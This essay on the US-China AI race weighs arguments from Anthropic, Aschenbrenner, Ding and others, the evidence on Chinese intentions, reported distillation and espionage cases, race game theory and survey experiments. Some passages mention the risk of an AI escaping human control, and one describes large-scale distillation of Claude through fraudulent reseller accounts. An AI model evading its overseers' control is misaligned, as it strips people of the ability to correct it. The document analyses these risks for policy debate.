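Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, answered Anthropic in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI (2026). He mainly objects that inventing a technology first doesn't make a country powerful until people learn to use it. He has studied more than ten technologies used across the whole economy and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a government to deploy new military abilities "in weeks, not years."

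Ding accepts that AI might spread faster if it improves itself. But he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software without writing any code by hand. They had to reorganize their jobs around the AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up its poor work. He expects a whole economy or army to take much longer to reorganize.

He also doubts that China would be better than America at putting AI to use. Chinese businesses, for example, adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He rejects the choice between a democratic and an authoritarian AI world because the two countries' technologies are already mixed. For instance, the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use a Chinese model.

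If AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power, the case for chip controls weakens, because China would have time to build its own chip industry and the controls would give it a reason to do so. One reader replied that Ding hardly considers the possibility that AI will soon speed up its own development. That is a fair criticism. Ding's history is also a better guide to factories and armies than to hacking, the clearest exception to his pattern, because a small team can use a new model to find security flaws without reorganizing an army. According to Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

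Ding also doubts that a large American lead would be safer. He cites a mathematical model of AI races in which adding competitors sometimes reduces the danger, but that result is about the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's advantage, so it supports him only loosely. He makes a stronger point about diplomacy. He welcomes Anthropic's interest in safety talks but says that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if monitoring devices on chips turn out to be a good way to check compliance with a deal. China can hardly agree to monitoring on American chips that it isn't allowed to buy. Ding grants that the controls may still be worthwhile, but wants Anthropic to admit that they make cooperation harder.

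### Would American dominance bring security?

Some critics who approach the question through international relations think the United States could win the race and still not be safe. They argue that better technology doesn't decide every war, because countries rarely fight with everything they have. America left Afghanistan in 2021 despite an enormous technological advantage. Dominance also doesn't let a country dictate what others do. In the 1990s, with the Soviet Union gone, the United States couldn't prevent India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. Trying to dominate can frighten other countries into arming themselves or joining forces, and treating all AI progress as a security threat may help create such a threat.

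Aschenbrenner takes as his model the way America limited the spread of nuclear weapons, by offering help with peaceful nuclear technology and backing the rules with military power. He calls this the only path "that's been shown to work." His critics reply that the Cold War included many near misses and that the world survived it partly by luck. Aschenbrenner agrees about the luck but concludes that America needs a bigger lead this time.

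He could also answer that no country in these examples had the power to disarm all its rivals. If superintelligence gives a country that power, we can learn little from Afghanistan. But other governments would see America approaching that power and could react before America had it. The critics are therefore most convincing about the years before victory, when Aschenbrenner wants to put off a deal. Some critics still favor export controls, provided that America also keeps working with China on safety.

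### Money and motives

Critics often mention that these writers have something to gain. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on his thesis. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that sell cheaper models, and its proposals would weaken those companies and help American ones sell abroad. Ding adds that it is odd for Anthropic to complain about copying when it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books. He also thinks Anthropic escapes criticism because many of the experts who could criticize it work there or hope to.

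None of this makes the arguments wrong. People often invest in what they already believe, and Aschenbrenner says he gave up nearly a million dollars in equity rather than sign a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. Likewise, the case against chip export controls isn't wrong just because Nvidia would profit from ending them. Readers can check figures on chip production no matter who quotes them. A commercial interest matters more when outsiders have to take a company's word for something, such as how much its competitors have learned from its models.

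### How Aschenbrenner's predictions about China have fared

In *How did Leopold do?*, Jamie Harris (2026) asked Claude to compare Aschenbrenner's predictions with the evidence up to March 2026. Claude rated most of his specific predictions about China as correct, including those about chips, electricity, espionage and Beijing's growing interest in AI. The assessment is rough, and Claude's maker takes part in the debate. A commenter on the post saw little or no sign of a big Chinese push to scale up AI, and noted that Beijing had discouraged imports of Nvidia chips. Aschenbrenner's prediction that crucial secrets would leak within two years is hard to grade, because successful spying leaves little public trace.

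Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake was expecting freely available models to fall far behind. An AI-assisted review, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), puts the best Chinese models only three to six months behind the leading American ones and credits them with real innovations. Its author concludes that locking down the labs would delay China's access to the technology but wouldn't prevent it. A commenter replied that the gap was still large enough to make the race urgent. Aschenbrenner's view is that a few months could decide everything, so a delay would still be valuable.

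Aschenbrenner was less successful at predicting what Washington would do. As *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) points out, the leading companies haven't merged, Congress hasn't provided trillions of dollars, and export controls have loosened. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some powerful chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Aschenbrenner's deadline for a government AGI project runs until 2028.

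## Is China racing and stealing as the stories say?

The case for an American lead depends on the beliefs that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States does and that China steals American AI to catch up. People often treat evidence for either belief as evidence for both.

### The case that the race is mostly American

Much of the skepticism about whether China is racing comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and who, with Stephen Cave, warned about talk of an AI race in 2018. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He means a race in which both sides are trying to reach AGI first. He accepts that the two countries compete over AI, and in an essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher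 on Chinese AI policy, call some rivalry inevitable.

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of the influential people who advise China's leaders on policy don't expect AGI soon, and see today's AI as a promising step that probably won't be enough. The leaders haven't made AGI a national target, and it isn't clear that they want it in the form Americans have in mind. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a large state investment like the Manhattan Project. They also describe reforms that run against the nationalization in *AI 2027*, including a 2024 resolution by the party leadership that led to an April 2025 law promising private companies stronger protection. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say it is too early to know how much will change.

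China's official plans mostly fit this account. The broadest is the AI+ Initiative of 2025, which Transformer reports contains no mention of AGI or superintelligence. Officials modeled it on Internet+, a 2015 program to spread the internet through the economy, and they want AI to raise growth and make up for an aging population. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes the goal as integrating AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030 and says America has no equivalent. China's population has shrunk for four straight years, and 19 percent of its young people are out of work. These problems give the government good reason to want robots and cheap software now, whatever it thinks about superintelligence.

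Two American specialists on Chinese technology made much the same point to Transformer. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Chinese developers are racing along "other axes of progress," such as efficiency and getting AI into physical products. Chinese developers also have far less money than American ones. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

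Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, gave Transformer a more practical explanation: with so few advanced chips, Chinese companies would be unwise to bet everything on ever-larger models. Hawks can use this explanation too, because if only a shortage of chips keeps Chinese companies out of the race, selling them more might bring them in.

The skeptical sources are also less independent of one another than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the paper on the "fiction" and co-wrote both the essay with Loke and the study behind Transformer's article. Rendall and colleagues quote him to support their view that China isn't obviously racing. Two of those colleagues, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already denied in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that an AGI race was under way. So the skeptical case depends less on how many people make it than on the official plans and on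 what specialists such as Sheehan and Chan know about how China is governed.

Official plans are public, and a government could prepare for a race without announcing it. Rendall and colleagues allow for this by limiting their claim to how China talks and behaves in public. They add that they don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that both sides imposed during the nuclear arms race.

### A disputed phrase in the Five-Year Plan

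China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is harder to interpret than the AI+ Initiative. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI, five times as many as in the previous plan, and computing power has its own chapter. The planners also write that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence."

Transformer considers this wording cautious and noncommittal. It also points out that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence," which suggests a tool with many applications, not a machine that overtakes people. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, disputes that reading. It accepts that the reading was safe in 2017, when Beijing used the same term. But the new plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so the term presumably means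 something else there.

ChinaTalk seems to be right about the term, but Transformer has a point about the verb. "Explore" commits nobody to a deadline or a budget, and China's planners can set targets when they want to.

ChinaTalk also reports that more and more Chinese scientists see self-improving AI as a promising path to AGI, but that they don't expect the rapid, software-driven explosion that many in Silicon Valley do. Some prominent ones, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think AGI will need a body and contact with the physical world. A lead of a few months can be decisive only if AI improves itself very quickly, so someone who expects factories, robots and years of gradual progress has little reason to sacrifice safety for a head start.

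### Signs that China may be joining

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also set out a path to superintelligence. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post about the Chinese debate (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training." Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea." The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, which would make Wu an exception.

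Chinese AI companies also measure themselves against American models. In June 2026, Zhipu's cofounder Jie Tang told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Mythos's hacking abilities had alarmed the White House. Chinese companies, like American ones, have commercial reasons to boast, but the effort to catch up is real.

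Evidence about the government is more mixed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions an investment of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, in AI and robotics. The Bank of China, a state-owned bank, announced the investment, which covers the industry broadly and may not amount to a national mobilization. American companies, by comparison, are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. The same paper cites reports that China has warned its AI leaders not to travel to the United States because they might reveal secrets or be held as bargaining chips. Governments in *AI 2027* treat researchers as strategic assets in much the same way, but a government might do this to protect any valuable industry.

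China could mobilize quickly if its leaders changed their minds. VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much electricity capacity as the United States over the next five years, and China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Evidence about Beijing's current intentions could therefore go out of date sooner than evidence about its industrial capacity.

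In the second half of 2026, Chinese officials began to discuss superintelligence more openly. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The name is weak evidence of a shared goal, because Trump had taken to calling AI "super intelligence" and the Chinese foreign ministry responded politely to the new term (CNA, 2026, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*).

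In mid-November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion," AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and the article doesn't call for slowing down. Days later, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short published account adds little detail.

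In *AI 2027*, China's leader starts nationalizing AI research once he takes the technology seriously. So far, the visible results of official interest in China have been warnings and talks. But people who believe superintelligence may come soon have reason both to restrain it and to want it first, so the *Qiushi* article could come before either restraint or a race. The article does weaken the claim that nobody in authority in China thinks in terms of superintelligence.

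Chinese officials also worry that AI could destabilize China itself. In September, The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) described Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart. That month, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare" against the country and its political system. A government with that fear will want tight control over its AI companies, and outsiders could easily mistake that control for the start of a national AGI project.

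### Mid-2026 in the story and in the world

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government has begun by mid-2026 to pool the country's AI companies, researchers and chips under DeepCent. No such pooling is publicly visible. Transformer had found no such move by May 2026, and VandeHei, writing in September, described a state preoccupied with adoption and control. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu remain separate companies with competing models. Parts of a secret program could escape notice, but one that took most of the country's new chips would leave its best companies short of them, yet those companies keep releasing strong models.

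*AI 2027* did much better on the size of the gap, putting DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain. The leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so outsiders can test them. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking and related skills. Both measure the lag by how many months earlier closed models performed as well.

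| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning (furniture assembly) | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, though the best open models are Chinese. They also leave out unreleased models. American companies have stronger models than those they sell, so their real lead may be longer. This matters for *AI 2027*, in which China steals an unreleased model, Agent-2.

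Even so, the gap hasn't widened much by these estimates. Epoch AI's overall figure rose by about a month between October 2025 and May 2026, and the lag AISI estimates in cyber abilities has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it found for most of 2025. In the story, the intelligence agencies turn to theft because China is falling further behind. Real Chinese companies have stayed within several months of the frontier without any publicly confirmed theft of weights. If they can keep doing so, Beijing has less need for the risky theft in the story.

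Open publication is also odd for anyone who expects a short lead to bring world domination, because anybody can download these models, including the US military and Anthropic's engineers. Publishing openly makes good sense for companies that are behind and want customers. VandeHei notes that five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, are Chinese. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the government will keep supporting open models because they also win China goodwill abroad.

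This could change once a Chinese company has a model as good at hacking as Mythos. ChinaTalk asks whether Xi would license such a model, lock it down or let the company release it. If he locked it down, the skeptics would lose some of their best evidence, although he might do it only to protect Chinese networks.

### What is known about stealing

The copying of American models through distillation is much better documented than the theft of their weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying abilities from Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread their requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and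 mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000, less than 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Most of the requests concerned programming, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek, for instance, asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek material for teaching its own model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

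Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. These claims are fairly specific, but Anthropic published totals and descriptions, not the records behind them. It also uses the accusation to argue for export controls. OpenAI has made a similar complaint about DeepSeek, including in a memo to a congressional committee that same month.

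It is unclear whether distillation counts as stealing. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where "industry standard practice begins." Using false accounts to get around a ban is harder to defend than distillation itself. If Anthropic is right, Chinese companies have broken rules on a large scale to copy American AI.

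These campaigns still differ from the theft in *AI 2027* in two important ways. The companies obtained Claude's answers, not its weights, and probably got only part of its ability. Anthropic also blames the companies and doesn't claim that the government ordered the campaigns, though it says that some foreign AI companies are subject to the Communist Party's control.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers while secretly building ties to Chinese technology companies, including one he founded. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, but Ding looks more like an entrepreneur who hoped for state support than a spy planted by Beijing. He didn't take a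 trained model, so his case is closer to the years of leaks from American companies in the background of *AI 2027* than to the theft of Agent-2.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing a leading American model's weights. The anonymous insiders in Gladstone's report said that such thefts happen regularly, but outsiders cannot check this. A company that had lost its best model might keep quiet to protect its reputation, and a government might do so to protect its sources. The lack of a public case is therefore only mildly reassuring, and it does not refute *AI 2027*, which sets the theft in February 2027.

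### Why theft wouldn't prove a race

The evidence that people and companies in China copy American AI without permission is stronger than the evidence that China's government is racing to superintelligence. The evidence of copying includes a court conviction and a detailed accusation against three companies. The narrower claim that the Chinese state takes frontier weights is plausible but unproven. The best evidence that the government is racing to superintelligence is some executives' ambitions and one phrase in a long plan, while most of what it visibly does seems aimed at spreading AI through the economy.

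If China were caught with a stolen AI model, that would be much weaker evidence that it is racing the US than people in Washington would probably assume, because countries and companies steal technology for many reasons. In 2018, an American jury convicted the Chinese company Sinovel of stealing wind turbine software, and its wish to avoid paying for the software is enough to explain the theft.

A state would also have reasons to steal an AI model even if its officials considered superintelligence a fantasy. China's best open models are about half a year behind American ones in cyber abilities, so its security services might want an American model to break into foreign networks or to find the flaws in their own before American hackers do. They might also want to know what the other side can do.

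What China did with a stolen model would be better evidence of a race than the theft itself. In *AI 2027*, China runs the stolen model on a large share of its chips to speed up AI research. If real Chinese companies suddenly had to pool their chips, stopped publishing weights and sent their best researchers to a closed site, the premise that China is racing would look much stronger, even if nobody had stolen anything. If the thieves used the model mainly for hacking, or passed it to companies that sell chatbots, the theft would look like ordinary espionage.

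Washington might act before it knows China's intentions. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that some people in each country see AI as a contest for permanent dominance while others see it as a normal, though important, technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the bomb could do. A theft that Beijing regarded as industrial espionage could look to the White House like an attempt to gain permanent dominance.

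## Can telling the story make the race more likely?

A story about a race could help start one if governments believed it. American officials would conclude that China is racing to superintelligence and will steal whatever it can't build, so they would speed up American development and treat China as an enemy. Chinese officials would then suspect Washington of seeking a permanent advantage and begin a race they hadn't planned. Each government would take the other's effort as proof that its suspicions were right.

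Even if a race is already under way, a story might make it faster or more hostile.

### From race talk to a race

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned about talk of an AI race, but they also wrote that it reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a limited pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals for AI. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

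A 2019 commentary in Foreign Affairs argued more bluntly that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, not falling behind, because that perception would make everyone rush out unsafe systems. On this view, talk of a race can do harm even if China never wants superintelligence, since companies and armies may skip safety tests if they think someone is about to overtake them. The contributors to a 2026 essay collection from Cambridge, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, likewise think the race framing is powerful mainly because it can be self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

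Rendall and colleagues apply the argument to superintelligence. They write that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, and they warn Washington not to goad China. America could lose such a race or set off a war that turns nuclear, and both countries could lose control of their AI.

They also point out that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will probably underestimate the danger of AI escaping control, but are also less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. A convincing scenario weakens that disbelief. If *AI 2027* works as intended, officials will worry more about their own AI, but they will also have more reason to fear what the other country is doing in its data centers.

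### Could American talk wake China up?

When a podcast host asked Aschenbrenner whether *Situational Awareness* might draw China's attention to AGI, he admitted there was a tradeoff and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read it.

The political writer Richard Hanania thinks this answer misses the main danger. He argues that the essay could influence China even if Xi Jinping never reads it, because if American officials start to treat AI as a matter of national security, Chinese officials will notice and start to think the same way. He also argues that governments often copy their peers instead of working out what would serve their goals. His example is genetics. Some Americans predicted that China would engineer a generation of brilliant children, but when He Jiankui created the first gene-edited baby and Western ethicists protested, China sent him to prison for three years.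 Hanania suspects that China would have been keener on genetic enhancement if Western governments had spent twenty years calling it a source of national power.

He lists Western ideas that spread to China, including communism, market reforms and the fear of overpopulation behind the one-child policy. He also mentions the students who called for Western-style democracy at Tiananmen Square, but that example weakens his argument because the government crushed their protest. China's leaders evidently choose which foreign ideas to adopt. None of these examples shows that they would learn to race from American talk about AI. They might learn it from American actions, such as export controls, or from the technology itself.

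Hanania's theory also offers some hope, because if Chinese officials copy American priorities, they might copy American restraint too. He is more optimistic than most people about an agreement to slow down. In the meantime, he suggests that AI companies improve their security quietly, which is hard to reconcile with publishing a scenario about Chinese spies.

### Whose survival is at stake?

*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) uses securitization theory to explain how an essay could change policy. In this theory, calling something a threat to survival works only if the speaker has authority and the audience agrees. The number of deaths doesn't determine whether people treat something as such a threat. Deogin imagines a coal plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighboring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but if a missile killed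 five of its people, it might well bomb the launch site.

A threat can be presented as facing one nation or all of humanity. Deogin draws on a 2023 dissertation by Nathan Sears, who examined ten attempts to make governments treat something as a threat to all of humanity, from atomic energy in the 1940s to climate change and AI. Sears found that these attempts failed when the great powers were more concerned with protecting themselves from each other. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the United States and the Soviet Union already saw themselves as rivals in an arms race. Efforts to protect the ozone layer and to limit biological weapons had more success.

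Deogin argues that Aschenbrenner presents AI as a threat to America rather than to humanity. *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of an automated AI researcher, and Deogin concludes that he sees China, not AI, as the threat. That isn't quite fair, because Aschenbrenner worries about theft partly for safety reasons.

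*AI 2027* is harder to classify. China is the threat in the chapters about the theft, but in the "race" ending, AI threatens everyone, including the Chinese. The scenario's effect on officials may depend on which part they remember.

Deogin has a good reply to people who want America to build a lead over China and then use it to work on safety. A government will only pay for a large lead if it is very afraid of China, and that fear won't go away once the lead exists. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb project had failed.

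Stephen Clare, a commenter on the essay, objected that it treats the problem as a choice between narratives and neglects incentives, especially the temptation to cheat, which led Aschenbrenner to dismiss a treaty. Sears's cases may support Clare as well as Deogin. Countries gain power from nuclear weapons but not from damaging the ozone layer, so incentives might explain why governments cooperated on protecting the ozone layer but not on nuclear weapons.

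### The race as a game

Game theory can show when a story could affect whether countries race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence instead creates a trust dilemma, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Their reason is that racing is dangerous even for the winner, since it could provoke an attack, produce an AI that nobody controls, or give a few people at home enough power to end democracy.

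Consider an invented example. A government values the possible outcomes like this:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The government holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The government races** | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the government's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + (1 − p). The government should therefore hold back if p is more than 1/2.

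Suppose p is 0.6. Holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so the government holds back. Then its officials read a story about the rival's spies, and p falls to 0.4. Holding back is now worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so the government races. The rival sees this and races too, so the prediction of a race comes true. Each gets 1 instead of 4.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the government should race even if it is certain that the rival will hold back. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and stories about trust don't affect the government's best choice. Clare's objection amounts to saying that the true value is closer to 5 than to 3. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that being first to AGI is so valuable that America and China are racing even though both know the technology is unsafe.

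A story can also change what officials think racing is worth. Suppose the story about spies also shows the winner losing control of its AI, and the government lowers the value of racing alone from 3 to 2. The threshold for p falls to 1/3. At p = 0.4, holding back is still worth 1.6 but racing is worth only 1.4, so the government holds back after all. *AI 2027* contains both a theft and such a warning, so it could push a government in either direction.

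Finally, a story could encourage racing by making defeat look worse, without reducing trust. If the government values being left behind at −1 instead of 0, and racing alone is worth 3 again, the threshold rises to 2/3. A government at p = 0.6 would then race, although it trusts its rival as much as before. The remark in *AI 2027* that a pause could give China "control over the future" might have this effect.

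All these thresholds come from one formula, L / (L + G). L is how much worse it is to hold back while the rival races than to race too. G is how much better it is for both sides to hold back than to race while the rival holds back. If G is zero or negative, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice.

Katzke and Futerman choose numbers that favor restraint much more strongly. They give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0. (Their table swaps the values for racing alone and being left behind, apparently by mistake.) The threshold is then 1/9, so a story would have to destroy almost all trust to start a race. This is also why they think an agreement could survive with imperfect checks. But nobody knows the real values, and the conclusion depends heavily on them.

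The value of racing depends partly on whether the winner could dominate the world. Mateusz, a writer at Katzke's research group, Convergence Analysis, doubts that the United States could soon build AI that would let it impose its values on China without unacceptable moral harm. He offers what he admits is a loose comparison with the people of North Sentinel Island, who have driven off every attempt at contact despite having only stone-age technology. If he is right, racing alone is worth less than its supporters think.

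Theft also makes racing less valuable, because rivals that can steal from an American superintelligence project may keep up with it. Katzke and Futerman expect rivals that can't steal from it to consider attacking it. An official who believes the theft scenario in *AI 2027* therefore has some reason to doubt that racing is worthwhile, although he may decide instead that the project needs better security.

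In another of their examples, American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. They regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, so a government that puts its own survival first will build it. A warning about AI raises the first estimate, while a story about Chinese theft may raise the second by making China look more determined. China can't steal a superintelligence that America never builds, so theft is a poor reason to raise the second estimate, though China could steal the models leading up to one and finish the work itself.

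The game also assumes that both governments understand what superintelligence could do. Leaders who think of AI as an ordinary technology aren't in a trust dilemma, because they see nothing worth racing for. A scenario that changes their minds could put them in one, which is a version of Hanania's worry.

### What happens when people read about an arms race?

Researchers can test part of the argument by giving people different messages and comparing their reactions. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) ran such an experiment in a survey of 2,000 American adults, published in the report *Artificial intelligence*. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of that report, describes the experiment in detail.

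All the participants first read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some read nothing more. The researchers randomly assigned the others to read one of three short news articles:

- One article urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior national security official.
- Another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk.
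- The last gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

The participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if America had to give up some of its advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, so support for one policy barely predicted support for the other.

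Only the article with the Musk quotation made a clear difference. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, according to GovAI, although the chapter doesn't explain the scale behind that figure. The nationalist article had little effect, which is mildly reassuring because it directly appealed to people to beat China and didn't make them noticeably more hawkish. But the article with the Hawking quotation also had little effect, even though it carried the same warning about war, so the effect of a warning may depend on details that nobody can predict.

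A more serious limitation for studying race framing is that even the people who read no article had just learned that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compares different responses to a race and can't show what happens when people first hear about one. The articles were also much shorter than a scenario like *AI 2027*, and none was about theft.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. The same share rated how concerned they would be if China led at 6 or more. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but weren't more worried about China. RAND thinks this suggests that the worry comes from broader attitudes toward China. If so, a story about AI may not add much to it.

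Many Americans also think China is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that Americans were three times as likely to say China was more advanced in AI as to say the United States was, though many weren't sure. The scenarios can't be the only cause, because the 2019 report already found a slight tendency to rate China's AI research above America's.

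People can still favor caution when China is mentioned. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a poll of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter AI regulation even if America might lose its lead. The poll doesn't show how many more would have preferred it if nobody had mentioned China.

Warnings about AI might not make racing look less attractive in the game above, because people who fear AI may want their own army to have it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military use, though the researchers had expected them to be less supportive. This is a correlation, and it concerns weapons and surveillance, not superintelligence.

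Officials, not the public, decide whether to start a race, and they also hear from intelligence agencies and from the technology companies whose lobbying Transformer traced. An official who believes in the race may have got the idea from these sources, and a survey of ordinary Americans can't show how much a scenario added to that belief.

### The missile gap and the German bomb

Critics of race talk often cite the Cold War as evidence that a mistaken belief can drive an arms race. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a 2022 article by Belfield and Ruhl in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use them to blackmail the world or strike first, so they called for a crash program to catch up. In 1961, American intelligence estimated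 that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty.

The American army and navy had doubted the gap, but the government sidelined their objections and kept the true figures secret for years. Belfield and Ruhl believe that better intelligence could have delayed the missiles, which leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

The missile gap shows that a country can race against a rival that is far behind. A similar mistake about AI might last longer, because satellites can photograph missiles but not a model's capabilities. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't exist.

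In other ways the comparison is weaker. China's best AI models are within months of America's, so the rival is real. People disagree mostly about what China's leaders want, and counting chips or models can't settle that the way the 1961 estimate settled the number of missiles. The case also supports only half of the self-fulfilling argument, because it shows a false belief speeding up only one side. The Soviet Union later built a large missile force, but it might have done so anyway.

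The history of the atomic bomb more closely matches a story about theft. Many of the scientists who pushed for the American bomb feared that Germany would build one first, but Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942. The Americans finished their bomb, and Soviet spies stole its secrets. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, the Soviet Union couldn't have built its own bomb so quickly without the American project. In *AI 2027*, China likewise catches up by stealing a model that an American company built in a hurry, partly because it wanted to beat China.

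But the scientists of 1942 couldn't know what Hitler intended, and Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to go ahead on the evidence they had. They advise today's officials to find out as much as possible about what a rival is doing before deciding they are in a race.

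## Have these stories made Washington more hawkish?

The best-documented reader of *AI 2027* in the US government is Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025, less than two months after the story came out, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in a podcast interview that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on," apparently meaning Kokotajlo, an earlier guest. Vance didn't give the title, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says only that he "appeared to reference" the scenario.

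Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because of the arms race: "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If China didn't pause, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

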